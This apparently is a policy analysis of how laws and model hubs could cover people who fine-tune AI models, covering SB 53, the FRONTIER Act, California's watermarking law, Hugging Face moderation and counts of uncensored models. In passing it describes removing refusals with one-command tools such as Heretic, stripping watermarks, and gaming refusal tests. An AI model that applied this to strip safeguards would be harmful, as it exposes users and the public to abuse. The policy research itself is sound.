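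Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training and any later fine-tuning together, so the small team's modified copy is a "frontier model". But the law covers only a developer who "has used, or intends to use" more than 10²⁶ operations of computing power. The team used less than a millionth of that, so on the most natural reading it has no duties under SB 53.

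This wording may also leave some models above the threshold with no frontier developer. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 6 × 10²⁵ more. The total passes the threshold of 10²⁶, but neither company has used that many operations itself.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, also counts fine-tuning as part of the original training run. Unlike SB 53, it covers any entity that "has trained" a frontier model, even if someone else supplied the computing power. Fine-tuning is a form of training, so this wording might cover the small team. However, the draft applies only to companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue, which excludes the team. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework and hiring a licensed auditor,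 begin above $500 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the comparable laws in California, New York and Illinois have no revenue minimum for their basic duties.

In July the same sponsors introduced a successor, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which drops the $50 million minimum for basic duties. It covers any entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, which again includes the original run. A court could read this as counting only the computing the entity itself used, as in SB 53, or all the computing that went into the model. On the second reading, a five-person company would have to report critical safety incidents and publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day.

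| Measure | How it counts fine-tuning | Minimum revenue for basic duties | Small team modifying a model above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Separately, from 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million | None | Not covered |
| SB 53 (in force) | Added to the original run | None | Almost certainly not covered |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Added to the original run | $50 million | Not covered, because of revenue |
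| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Added to the original run | None | Unclear |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before a House committee, so its sponsors can still clarify the wording. The wording matters because the bill would override state laws such as SB 53, replacing a fairly clear definition with a less clear one. Counting only the operations an entity performs itself would protect small teams but repeat SB 53's gap. A separate threshold for fine-tuners, as in SB 1047, would avoid both problems.

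### Downloads and users

A trigger based on reach would focus duties on fine-tuners whose models affect many people. A tiny share of Hugging Face repositories accounts for nearly all downloads, so a regulator could cover most use while ignoring nearly all uploaders. This trigger would also cover the popular uncensored Qwen image generator, which no compute or revenue test would.

EU law already considers a model's reach. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model as posing a systemic risk, it presumes that the model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

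The site that hosts a model can count its downloads, but not how many people use it afterwards. One download might be for an automated test, or it might supply a product with a million users. The startup never publishes its model, so its download count is zero. Only the startup and the shops it serves know how many customers talk to the assistant.

A trigger based on reach also acts late. The hobbyist can't know before uploading her adapter that it will become popular, and by the time it does, thousands of people have copies she can't recall. She would face new duties because of other people's choices. A dishonest uploader could stay below the limit by splitting downloads among several accounts, and someone who wants a dangerous model for personal use needs only one download. California lawmakers have already removed one threshold based on user numbers.

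### Revenue

Revenue is the easiest trigger to check, because companies already keep accounts that authorities can inspect. In an appendix listing possible criteria for regulating fine-tuners, Williams and colleagues cite this as an advantage, along with larger companies' greater resources, but they call size a poor proxy for risk. A revenue threshold would cover a large firm that adjusts its chatbot's tone but miss someone who publishes an uncensored model for free. Because compliance has a high fixed cost, there is good reason to use a revenue threshold to protect small companies from ruin, but it is less suited to identifying dangerous models.

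Many large universities take in more than $500 million a year, and a research group might count as part of its university. If a law used revenue alone, a doctoral student's model could carry the same duties as a major company's. The American measures avoid this for small models because they also set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations.

Revenue can also lag behind capability, since a young company may spend billions on computing before it sells much. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by also looking at spending. It counts a developer as "large" only if, over three years, it spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had more than $50 million in revenue. A heavily funded laboratory with nothing to sell would therefore not count as large.

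### Commercial activity and exemptions by role

Lawmakers can also base duties on what a person does with the model. Under the AI Act, someone places a model on the market only if they supply it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not users pay. This covers the startup but probably not the hobbyist who shares an adapter for free.

The line between monetised and free models is not always clear. For its open-source exemptions, the Commission treats a model as monetised if users have to buy support to get access, or if the provider hosts it only on a site that shows paid advertisements. Optional paid services don't count. A regulator can usually see prices and licences, but it may have to investigate whether a "free" model brings its maker consulting work.

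The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, shows how to divide duties by role. Williams and colleagues note that it also covers AI systems. It treats people differently according to what they do with open-source code:

- Volunteers who contribute code to someone else's project have no duties, and neither do people who publish free software without making money from it.
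- A foundation that gives lasting support to software intended for commercial use is an "open-source software steward". It needs a security policy and has to cooperate with authorities, but they can't fine it.
- A company that sells a product containing the code has the full duties, including care in choosing components made by others.

This approach would exempt hobbyists and usually university groups from the duty, and place it on startups that fine-tune models. It works well when a company builds a product from a hobbyist's adapter, because the company has to check the adapter before customers use it. But many people download role-playing models directly from hobbyists and run them at home. No company is involved in those cases, so nobody would have to check the models.

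California's law on collecting users' ages exempts openly licensed software, which suits operating systems built by volunteers. The same exemption would work poorly for fine-tuned models, because anyone, including the publisher of an uncensored model, could escape a safety duty by choosing an open licence. An exemption that depends on whether the activity is commercial is harder to claim just by changing the paperwork.

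### The effect of the change

The most relevant trigger is how much fine-tuning increased the model's risk. A law could, for example, require further action when the rate of harmful answers on a standard test rises by at least ten percentage points over the original model's. More than half of Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned versions would have met that threshold.

Anyone can measure this for an open-weight model. A regulator could download the model and run 300 prompts through it for about $10. For a private model, the fine-tuner has to run the test or give someone else access. With 300 independent prompts, a measured rate of 10% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 3.4 points. Using 3,000 prompts reduces the margin to 1.1 points, but only models close to the threshold need the larger test.

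Such a rule would sometimes apply to the wrong people. Software for crime novelists may answer requests that the original model refused, without harming anyone. A faulty judge may also mark meaningless answers as dangerous. The test would miss other harms, such as the startup's assistant disclosing a customer's order. A fine-tuner could also train the model to refuse little beyond the published prompts.

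Under an effect trigger, fine-tuners also can't know whether they owe a duty until they have tested the model, so the law has to require at least some of them to test first. This fits poorly with California's aim of letting developers know their legal position before training.

Legal scholars have tried to solve this by classifying modifications in advance. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Hacker and Holweg that treats system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial changes, and extensive fine-tuning, training on human feedback and jailbreaking as substantial ones. This would cover someone who deliberately removes refusals, but it would probably excuse the startup, because a short LoRA run on harmless conversations looks minor even when it does serious damage.

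EU law already has an effect-based trigger for high-risk systems, such as software that assesses students. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that anyone who substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider. Retraining counts as a substantial modification only if the original provider's safety assessment did not foresee or plan it. A provider could therefore describe in advance which retraining it has allowed for, and a fine-tuner who stayed within that description would know before starting that it would not become the provider. The same approach could work for ordinary chat models if upstream developers published the results of trial fine-tuning runs.

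### Other criteria and combinations

Williams and colleagues' appendix contains several further criteria, none of which works well alone:

| Criterion | Whom it could catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the parameters | Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model | Could seem to punish openness, and misses changes made through a company's service |
| Cost of the modification | Well-funded fine-tuners | Misses cheap removal of safeguards |
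| Type of data | Anyone who trains on material about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | The boundary with ordinary biology is hard to draw |
| Size of the original model | Anyone who modifies a very large model | Ignores what the modification did |
| Changes the upstream developer permits | Users of models with permissive terms | Encourages upstream developers to forbid more |
| Form of release | Anyone who releases a model for open-ended use | Other, equally risky forms of release may become more common |

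The data criterion deserves more attention than its place in a long list suggests, because it addresses dangerous knowledge, which refusal tests don't measure, and a fine-tuner can apply it before training. The university group would be a borderline case, since medical exam questions cover infectious disease. Lawmakers could reduce the uncertainty by naming kinds of material, such as methods for making a virus more transmissible.

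Williams and colleagues would combine three conditions: an unacceptable level of risk, a significant gain in capability on tasks used in high-risk fields, and a substantial amount of compute. They suggest starting the compute condition at about 10% of the threshold for upstream developers. Ten percent of the EU's systemic-risk threshold would be 10²⁴ FLOP, about two million times the compute for the 10 million tokens. A fine-tuner who met the conditions would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or under control.

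This combination would be hard to evade and would spare small teams, but it is designed for fine-tuning that makes a model more capable. It would miss nearly all accidental loss of refusals, which adds no capability and needs hardly any compute. Williams and colleagues recognise that a compute condition may cause practical difficulties and suggest using the amount of fine-tuning data instead. That test would miss the same cases.

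Lawmakers would do better to match each trigger to a duty. Large amounts of compute or dangerous training data would justify requiring capability tests, while commercial use or very wide distribution would justify requiring a standard refusal test. A bad result on the refusal test would justify requiring a repair. A company's revenue could then determine how much paperwork and outside auditing it has to pay for, but low revenue wouldn't excuse it from the refusal test.

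### The four fine-tuners under each trigger

In the table, all four use the 8-billion-parameter model from the example, except in the rows on very large models. The large firm has yearly revenue of €60 million, which is more than $50 million at recent exchange rates. The limits of 10,000 downloads or users and ten percentage points are illustrative and are not set by law.

| Trigger | Hobbyist | University group | Startup | Large firm |
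|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: one third of the original compute | No | No | No | No |
| EU: fixed figure of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | No | No | No | No |
| Williams and colleagues: 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No | No | No |
| SB 1047, modifying a model above 10²⁶ | No | No | No | No |
| SB 53, modifying a model above 10²⁶ | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| Great American AI Act, modifying a model above 10²⁶ | No | Possibly, if the whole university's revenue counts | No | Probably, for basic duties |
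| FRONTIER Act, modifying a model above 10²⁶ | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| 10,000 downloads | Probably not | Probably not | No, the model is private | No, the models are private |
| 10,000 users | Nobody knows | Nobody knows | Possibly, through the shops | Probably |
| Revenue above $50 million | No | Possibly | No | Yes |
| Revenue above $500 million | No | Possibly | No | No |
| Commercial activity | Probably not | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
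| Substantial change to a high-risk system | No | No | No | Depends on the customer |
| Training on weapons-related data | No | Borderline | No | Depends on the customer |
| Harmful answers up by ten points | Likely | Less likely | Likely | Varies by version |

The hobbyist and the startup are the most likely to damage their models' refusals, but no compute trigger covers them unless a court reads the FRONTIER Act broadly. A trigger based on commercial activity would cover the startup before it releases anything. The hobbyist is likely to be covered only by a trigger based on the effect of the change, and she won't discover that effect unless she or somebody else tests the adapter.

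## What happens when a law reaches small fine-tuners directly?

California's AI Transparency Act now applies to fine-tuners of any size, and it took effect for the smallest before anyone had explained how they could comply. The Act requires marks of origin in generated images, video and audio. It doesn't require models to refuse harmful requests, and it doesn't cover the hobbyist's role-playing adapter, the university group's medical model or the startup's assistant, because they all produce text. It is still relevant because it places a technical duty on anyone who publishes a modified model, and fine-tuning can remove origin marks just as it can remove refusals.

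### How the user threshold disappeared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) created the Act. It applied only to a "covered provider", meaning anyone who produced a publicly accessible generative AI system with more than one million monthly visitors or users. The provider had to offer a free tool for detecting its own content, let users add a visible label, and put a hidden, machine-readable mark in every image, video or sound recording. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, compares the mark to a "nutrition list".

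The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed the Act from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and extended it to other businesses. From 1 January 2027, large social media platforms and search engines must detect and display the marks, and sites that offer models for download must not knowingly offer a system that does not add them. Makers of cameras and phones will have duties from 2028.

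California enacted a third law, SB 1000, on 30 September 2026, less than two months after the Act began to apply. It took effect the same day and removed the one-million-user threshold. The enacted text, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), defines a covered provider as anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. It exempts only certain video games and, until 2029, assistive technology. Unpaid work and models published before the change are not exempt.

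Lawmakers meant to reach fine-tuners. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of the March draft, explains that the change places duties on people who download and modify open-source systems. Becker argued there that marking content costs little compared with developing a model, which is true for an upstream developer that spends millions. A fine-tuner may spend two dollars on computing, so getting the marks to work could easily cost more than the model.

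The change met little resistance. By June the Senate had passed the bill by 33 votes to 1, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) listed no opponents. Several groups wanted amendments, but the objections quoted in the two committees' analyses came from advocacy groups and TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, and none concerned the threshold. The lists of supporters and critics include no individual fine-tuners.

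### A hobbyist with an image model

Suppose the hobbyist fine-tunes an open-weight image generator on old botanical drawings and uploads the complete model to Hugging Face for free. Californians can download it, so she is very probably a covered provider, even if only a dozen people ever download it. If she uploaded only an adapter, which the Act doesn't mention, she could argue that it isn't a generative AI system because it can't produce an image without the original model.

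| Duty | What the Act requires | What it means for the hobbyist |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | Mark every image the model creates or alters, except for minor changes such as cropping | Users generate the images on their own computers, where she can't check them |
| Verification tool | Offer a free public tool that checks whether an image came from the model | She can direct users to somebody else's tool |
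| Notice to licensees | Inform licensees of their duties when granting the licence | A paragraph on the model's page would probably be enough |
| Response to known violations | Act within 72 hours if an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies | She doesn't have to look for violations |

The mark must include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the image. It can also link to a permanent web page with this information. A hobbyist who publishes under a pseudonym might have to include her legal name in every picture that strangers make with her model, because the Act doesn't specify whether a username is enough.

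Building a verification tool would probably be the most expensive duty. The tool has to accept uploaded files and web links, and other programs must be able to use it without visiting the provider's website. SB 1000 allows the hobbyist to rely on a third party's tool if that tool meets the Act's requirements, can read her model's marks and is clearly accessible through her system's user interface. Her model has no user interface, only a download page. A link on that page seems the obvious equivalent, but the wording leaves it unclear whether that would be enough. She also depends on someone else to keep a suitable tool running.

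The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day a covered provider breaks the law is a separate violation. A model that stayed online for 30 days without the required marks could cost her $150,000, plus the other side's legal fees. The penalty is the same for a hobbyist as for a company with a million users. Under the EU's AI Act, by comparison, the maximum fine depends on turnover, and for most breaches by the startup it would be €18,000.

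Only the state's Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue. They have little reason to spend public money suing someone whose model has a dozen downloads, and they would struggle to collect from a hobbyist in another country. A hobbyist's actual risk is therefore far smaller than these figures suggest. But her protection would depend on officials choosing not to sue, which is less secure than an exemption.

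### What is feasible when users hold the weights

The two main forms of origin mark are metadata, a record attached to the image file and often digitally signed, and invisible watermarks, which are patterns in the image itself. Both can be lost. WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people use video and other recordings as evidence, describes Content Credentials, a form of signed metadata, as the dominant technology. A Content Credentials signature matches only one exact version of a file, so cropping the image or saving it in another format breaks the link. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that screenshots, file compression and editing software can remove watermarks fairly easily.

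The Act nonetheless requires a mark that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". A company that runs its model on its own servers can at least make sure that every image has a mark when it reaches the user. The hobbyist can't, because separate software saves her model's images and writes the metadata, and a user can delete the marking step from that software. If the model itself adds a watermark, a user can fine-tune it to stop.

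SB 1000 limits the whole duty to what is "technically feasible". The wording best supports requiring the hobbyist to do what she can, because "to the extent" limits a duty without cancelling it. She would have to take steps such as supplying software that adds marks by default and checking that her training hasn't damaged a watermark in the original model. This might take her only an hour or two if the upstream developer provided the marking software. The most lenient reading is that she has no duty, because no mark on an open-weight model's images can be permanent. The harshest is that a removable mark never complies, which would mean nobody can lawfully publish an open-weight image model in California.

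SB 1000 also dropped the word "reasonable", which small fine-tuners could have relied on. According to the Assembly committee's summary, the 2024 law required the mark to contain the listed information only as far as this was "technically feasible and reasonable". A hobbyist could have argued that an expensive method was unreasonable for a free model. "Technically feasible" on its own suggests that cost doesn't matter as long as the method works.

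### The rule for sites that host models

SB 1000 greatly extended the reach of the hosting rule without amending it. When the Legislature adopted the rule in 2025, the requirement to add marks applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. It now applies to every publicly accessible image, video or audio model, so the hosting rule will cover the hobbyist's model from 1 January 2027. The rule also has no minimum size for hosts, so a university server that offers image models for download would count.

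A host breaks the rule only if it "knowingly" makes a non-compliant system available. Hugging Face can't tell from a file of weights whether a model's images will have marks, so it probably doesn't break the rule by hosting models it has never examined. A detailed complaint about the hobbyist's model could give it that knowledge. Hugging Face would then have to decide what is technically feasible for an open-weight model, which the Act leaves unclear, and removing the model would be the safest choice.

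Hosts also face the $5,000 penalty, but the provision that makes each day a separate violation doesn't cover them. The Act doesn't specify whether a violation is one model or one download. If it is one model, a host that knowingly hosted 1,000 non-compliant models would owe $5 million. Hosts therefore have much more reason than the hobbyist to worry about the law, and they can enforce it against her without going to court.

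### The dispute over open licences

The 2024 law required a provider to revoke the licence of anyone it knew had removed the marking function from its system. In 2026, GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, and fellow open-source companies Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs asked for changes to this requirement. The coalition argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable so that developers can safely build on one another's work. If a licence could end because of a state law, anyone who had built on the code would be less sure of their right to keep using it.

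The coalition also considered revocation unnecessary because the law already applied directly to developers who modify and deploy AI systems. It preferred the approach of an EU code of practice, which only requires open-source developers to describe good practice in their documentation. In effect, the upstream developers and hosting companies argued that the fine-tuner should bear the duty.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software, rejected the coalition's legal argument. Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, makes three main points:

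- **The systems aren't open source:** None of the widely used generative AI systems is free software, and GitHub named no system that the law would prevent anyone from distributing.
- **Permissive licences allow extra terms:** The MIT licence, for example, is irrevocable, but it lets people who redistribute the software add conditions. A developer could add one that satisfies California.
- **The GPL already provides for termination:** This widely used licence requires people who share modified software to pass on the same freedoms. It ends automatically for anyone who breaks its terms, and anyone who can't satisfy both the licence and another legal duty must stop distributing the software.

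The first point is persuasive for commercial services such as GitHub's Copilot, but it doesn't help the hobbyist. Developers publish the weights of image models under permissive licences, and even if those models don't meet the Conservancy's definition of free software, she still needs to know whether her permission can end. The second point works for new releases, but a developer can't add a condition to copies it has already licensed without one. The third shows that the GPL and the law don't contradict each other. But when someone can't comply with both, the GPL requires them to stop distributing, which is the outcome the coalition wanted to avoid.

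WITNESS sided with the Conservancy in August. It argued that termination was the only way to stop a licensee who had removed the marks, and that viewers would stop trusting marks if only some AI content had them.

### Notice, correction and reporting

The Legislature changed the provision several times before reaching a compromise.

| Version | What a provider must do about a licensee it knows has broken the rules | Time limit |
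|---|---|---|
| 2024 law | Revoke the licence | 96 hours |
| March 2026 draft | Revoke the licence | 48 hours |
| June 2026 draft | Terminate the licence, if it can identify the licensee | 72 hours |
| Enacted law | Terminate the licence or send a notice, if it can identify the licensee | 72 hours |

Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the result as a process of notice, remediation and reporting. Suppose the developer of the original image generator learns that the hobbyist's version no longer adds marks. The process would work as follows:

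1. The developer has 72 hours to end her licence or notify her of the problem. With an irrevocable licence, it would send the notice.
2. The hobbyist has to fix the model or stop using and sharing it. She must report which she has done within 96 hours of receiving the notice.
3. If she doesn't report back, or reports that she has done neither, the developer must report her to the Attorney General.

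The two time limits add up to a week. That may be enough to delete an upload, but it is short for someone who trains models in her spare time and may not check her messages. Even correcting the model in time may not protect her from a penalty. As a covered provider, she may already have been breaking the law every day, and the Act has no provision excusing any earlier violations.

The compromise avoids the licensing problem by placing the duty in the statute. An open licence gives the hobbyist the copyright owner's permission to use the model but can't exempt her from state law, so California can order her to fix or withdraw the model while her licence remains valid. This also addresses much of WITNESS's concern, because the law now applies directly to a licensee who ignores a notice.

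Under the 2025 text, public lawyers could seek only a court order and legal costs against a licensee who kept using a system after losing the licence. As enacted, SB 1000 drops that special rule, so the general $5,000 penalty appears to apply. However, a licensee who keeps a modified model private isn't a covered provider and has to restore the marks only after receiving a notice.

The law states that providers don't have to monitor or investigate what licensees do. This protects small developers, including the hobbyist, who becomes a licensor when other people build on her model. TechNet complained in June that the bill made model developers police their customers. But a developer that doesn't monitor its licensees will seldom learn of a violation. Most notices will probably follow complaints from outsiders, and an anonymous uploader may never receive a notice.

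### What a law on refusals could borrow

The third-party tool is the Act's most useful precedent for a law on safety testing, because a fine-tuner could meet a duty to test by using a shared service instead of building its own. Notice and correction would also suit accidental damage, but would do little to stop someone who removed a model's refusals on purpose and can upload the model again under another name.

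Origin marks are also easier to regulate than refusals. A program can check whether an image contains a valid mark. Measuring refusals takes hundreds of prompts and a judge that makes mistakes, and people disagree about which requests a model should refuse. If California's lawmakers struggled to define compliance for marks on open-weight models, a similar duty to preserve refusals would need much clearer instructions, such as a named test and a passing score.

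It is too early to tell whether small fine-tuners will comply with California's law, stop publishing or ignore it. By early December 2026, the wider definition had applied for just over two months, and the hosting rule had not taken effect. In *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the Senate Committee on Appropriations warned that covering more providers might bring more court cases, at a cost it could not estimate. Better evidence should come in 2027 from how many violations developers report to the Attorney General, how many image models hubs remove, and what share of new models come with working marks.

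## What can model hubs and fine-tuning services do?

Model hubs and fine-tuning services can catch much of the accidental damage that small fine-tuners miss. A hub can give every uploaded model the same short test and publish the result. A fine-tuning service can test and repair each model before delivering it to the customer. Both can do much less about people who remove safeguards on purpose, because those people can switch to another hub or train an open-weight model on their own computers.

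### Why regulators are interested in hubs

A regulator would struggle to contact every fine-tuner, since many live abroad and give only a username. But most people who share a model use one of a few sites. Hugging Face, one of these sites, has more than 18 million users, according to NVIDIA's chief executive in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026).

In 2024, Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* described hosting services as an often overlooked part of the supply chain. Regulators have since taken more notice. California's rule for sites that host image, video and audio models takes effect in January 2027, and Australia already regulates hubs. eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025) treats a "model distribution platform" as a separate kind of service. Such a platform must follow a set list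 of measures but doesn't have to assess its own risks.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, compares hubs to app stores and calls them "gatekeepers". It warned Hugging Face that Australians were downloading models from the site and using them to create child sexual exploitation material. Hugging Face then changed its terms for all account holders. If Hugging Face learns of a breach of the new terms and doesn't act, eSafety can seek a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

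### What a hub can do at each stage

| Stage | What a hub can do | What Hugging Face does |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Require documentation and the name of the parent model, scan the files, run a safety test | Scans files for malicious code; naming the parent is optional |
| Display | Show the parent model and test results, label the model, rank it lower | Shows the parent if the uploader names it; can add a "Not for All Audiences" tag or stop ranking the model |
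| Download | Make users identify themselves or accept conditions | Makes users accept conditions for some models |
| After a complaint | Ask for changes, remove the model, suspend the account | Can do all three |

A safety test would be much more useful if the hub also recorded each model's parent. A model that never had any safety training will fail a test of refusals, even if the fine-tuner did no damage. The hub has to compare each derivative with its parent to see what fine-tuning changed. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that uploaders can name the model they started from and users can then search for its derivatives. But Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* marks the parent model field as optional. If the hub made it compulsory, an upstream developer that discovered a problem could also warn everyone who had built on its model. Some uploaders would name a false parent,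 but the hub could often detect this by comparing the two models' parameters, since fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly.

Hugging Face already runs one automatic check. The security company Protect AI scans models for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading a model, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face*. The scan protects the user's computer but doesn't measure how the model responds to harmful requests. The hub could show safety test results on the same page, although these tests would cost more than the scan because the hub would have to run the model.

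A hub has far more control when it runs models on its own machines. Hugging Face's Spaces are small web applications that let visitors try a model in their browser. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the campaign group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks and had an AI model read the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these checked the output for harmful content, and none checked the user's request. This method would miss any checks that Hugging Face ran outside the Spaces' code.

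Bouchaud and Semenzin tested whether nine popular image-editing models would undress a person in an AI-generated picture, and seven did. They also published their own image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face, which recorded requests but returned an error message instead of a picture. Of 1,081 requests received in a week, 73% were sexual, and most of those were to undress or sexualise the person in the photograph. About 7% of the sexual requests targeted a child. A guard model run by Hugging Face could block many such requests, whoever built the Space.

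Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that the findings led France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, to refer the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator and a police reporting service. Bouchaud and Semenzin also describe an EU ban on AI systems that are designed to create sexual images of people without their consent, or that lack reasonable safeguards against doing so. The ban was due to take effect on 2 December 2026.

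### What the hubs require of fine-tuners

Hugging Face's terms already place a safety duty on everyone who uploads a model, including hobbyists. According to ConductAtlas' archived copy of the *Hugging Face Content Policy* from August 2026, users must take "appropriate steps" before uploading to minimise the risk that others could use the content to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The duty covers only these two harms. The policy doesn't specify a test, so a hobbyist who fine-tunes a text model on role-playing conversations might not know what she has to do.

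Hugging Face also bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Because this rule depends on a model's purpose, removing a model's refusals doesn't necessarily break it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, describes how unclear the rule's boundary is. In October the company removed a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name included "abliterated for offensive cyber". A month later, the same uploader still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting conditions. Hugging Face didn't respond when asked why it had removed one such model and not others.

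A rule based on a model's stated purpose is easy to evade, because an uploader can change the model's name and description without changing its parameters. It also misses models made unsafe by accident, because their uploaders don't describe them as unsafe.

GitHub, where people share code for building and running models, also judges projects by their purpose. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* prohibits projects that encourage the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or nonconsensual sexual images. GitHub's reviewers consider a project's settings, marketing, documentation and links. The rule doesn't require fine-tuners to test a derivative model or preserve its refusals.

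Enforcement on Hugging Face depends partly on complaints. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a model opens a public discussion. This lets the uploader reply, but it may discourage someone from reporting a sexual deepfake of herself.

### How many models have had their safeguards removed

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or about 1.7%. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Hugging Face had marked only 16.5% of the uncensored models as unsuitable for all audiences. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, but this average is a poor guide to a typical model, because the ten most popular had at least 2.5 million each.

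*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, gives a more recent count. The company searched Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored" in several languages, collected everything published by 15 prolific uploaders, and had GPT-5 classify the 17,727 results. It found 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies of such models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Nobody checked a sample of the classifications by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

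Removing refusals has become much easier. Heretic, a free tool released in late 2025, does it with a single command. The number of original uncensored models published each month rose from about 89 before its release to about 338 afterwards.

Removing an original model from a hub has limited effect because its compressed copies remain. Other users make these smaller versions, which run on home computers, and publish them under their own accounts or on Ollama, a separate service for downloading and running models. Three accounts produced 52% of the copies, so a hub could remove more of them by acting against those accounts than by pursuing the 1,055 or more people who made the originals. After 10a Labs collected its data, one of the three accounts disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies.

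Not everyone who downloads an uncensored model intends harm. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended such models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, such as tools for committing fraud or writing malware, and considered the rest ambiguous. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals simply turns a model into "an answering machine".

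These counts mostly reflect deliberate removal, because the researchers looked for models that people had advertised as uncensored. They miss most accidents.

### Deepfake models and the Civitai ban

In early 2025, Civitai, a popular hub for image models, allowed models of real people as long as nobody displayed them in a "mature or suggestive" context. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, collected all 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on the site, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some depicted people who were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

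Most of these models were LoRA adapters. Some uploaders had trained theirs on only 20 pictures, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes. In a closer study of two families of image models, 96% of the deepfake models depicted women. Civitai's rules applied mainly to the pictures on a model's page, so an uploader could show a clothed celebrity there and let users generate nude images with the model.

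Within weeks, pressure from payment companies led Civitai to ban several kinds of sexual content and stop people earning money from models of real people, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports. Card payments stopped anyway on 23 May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, and users could no longer start memberships or buy the site's currency.

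On 22 May, Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images of real people, even inoffensive ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) explained that this was a condition for continuing talks with specialist payment companies. Civitai also blamed new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

Many uploaders moved their models to a similar site, Tensor.Art, which soon announced restrictions of its own. Others used Hugging Face, where 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the banned models. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* later reported dozens of models on the site made specifically to generate pornographic images of celebrities, in violation of Hugging Face's rules.

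Five thousand is only about 15% of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The ban probably made deepfake models harder to find, even though determined users kept them available. But anyone who had already downloaded a model could keep using it, so the number of deepfakes may have fallen much less than the number of models on public sites.

### What it would cost to test every new language model

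A hub can't tell from a model's name whether fine-tuning has weakened its refusals, but it could give each new language model a short test. For Hugging Face, the cost can be estimated from these assumptions:

- **Uploads:** The site had about 1.2 million models at the start of 2025 and 2.9 million in July 2026, according to Hawkins and colleagues and to Bouchaud and Semenzin. That is an increase of about 94,000 a month. The number of uploads must be higher, because some users delete models.
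- **Share of language models:** Half of new models are language models. The 700,000 in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* were roughly half of all models on the site at the time.
- **Price:** Each test uses 300 prompts, an hour on an H100 at $6.88 and one cent per prompt for judging, or $9.88 in total.

Testing 47,000 models a month would cost the hub about $464,000 a month, or $5.6 million a year. It would need about 65 H100s running day and night. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

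| Assumption | Models tested | Price per test | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 47,000 | $9.88 | $464,000 |
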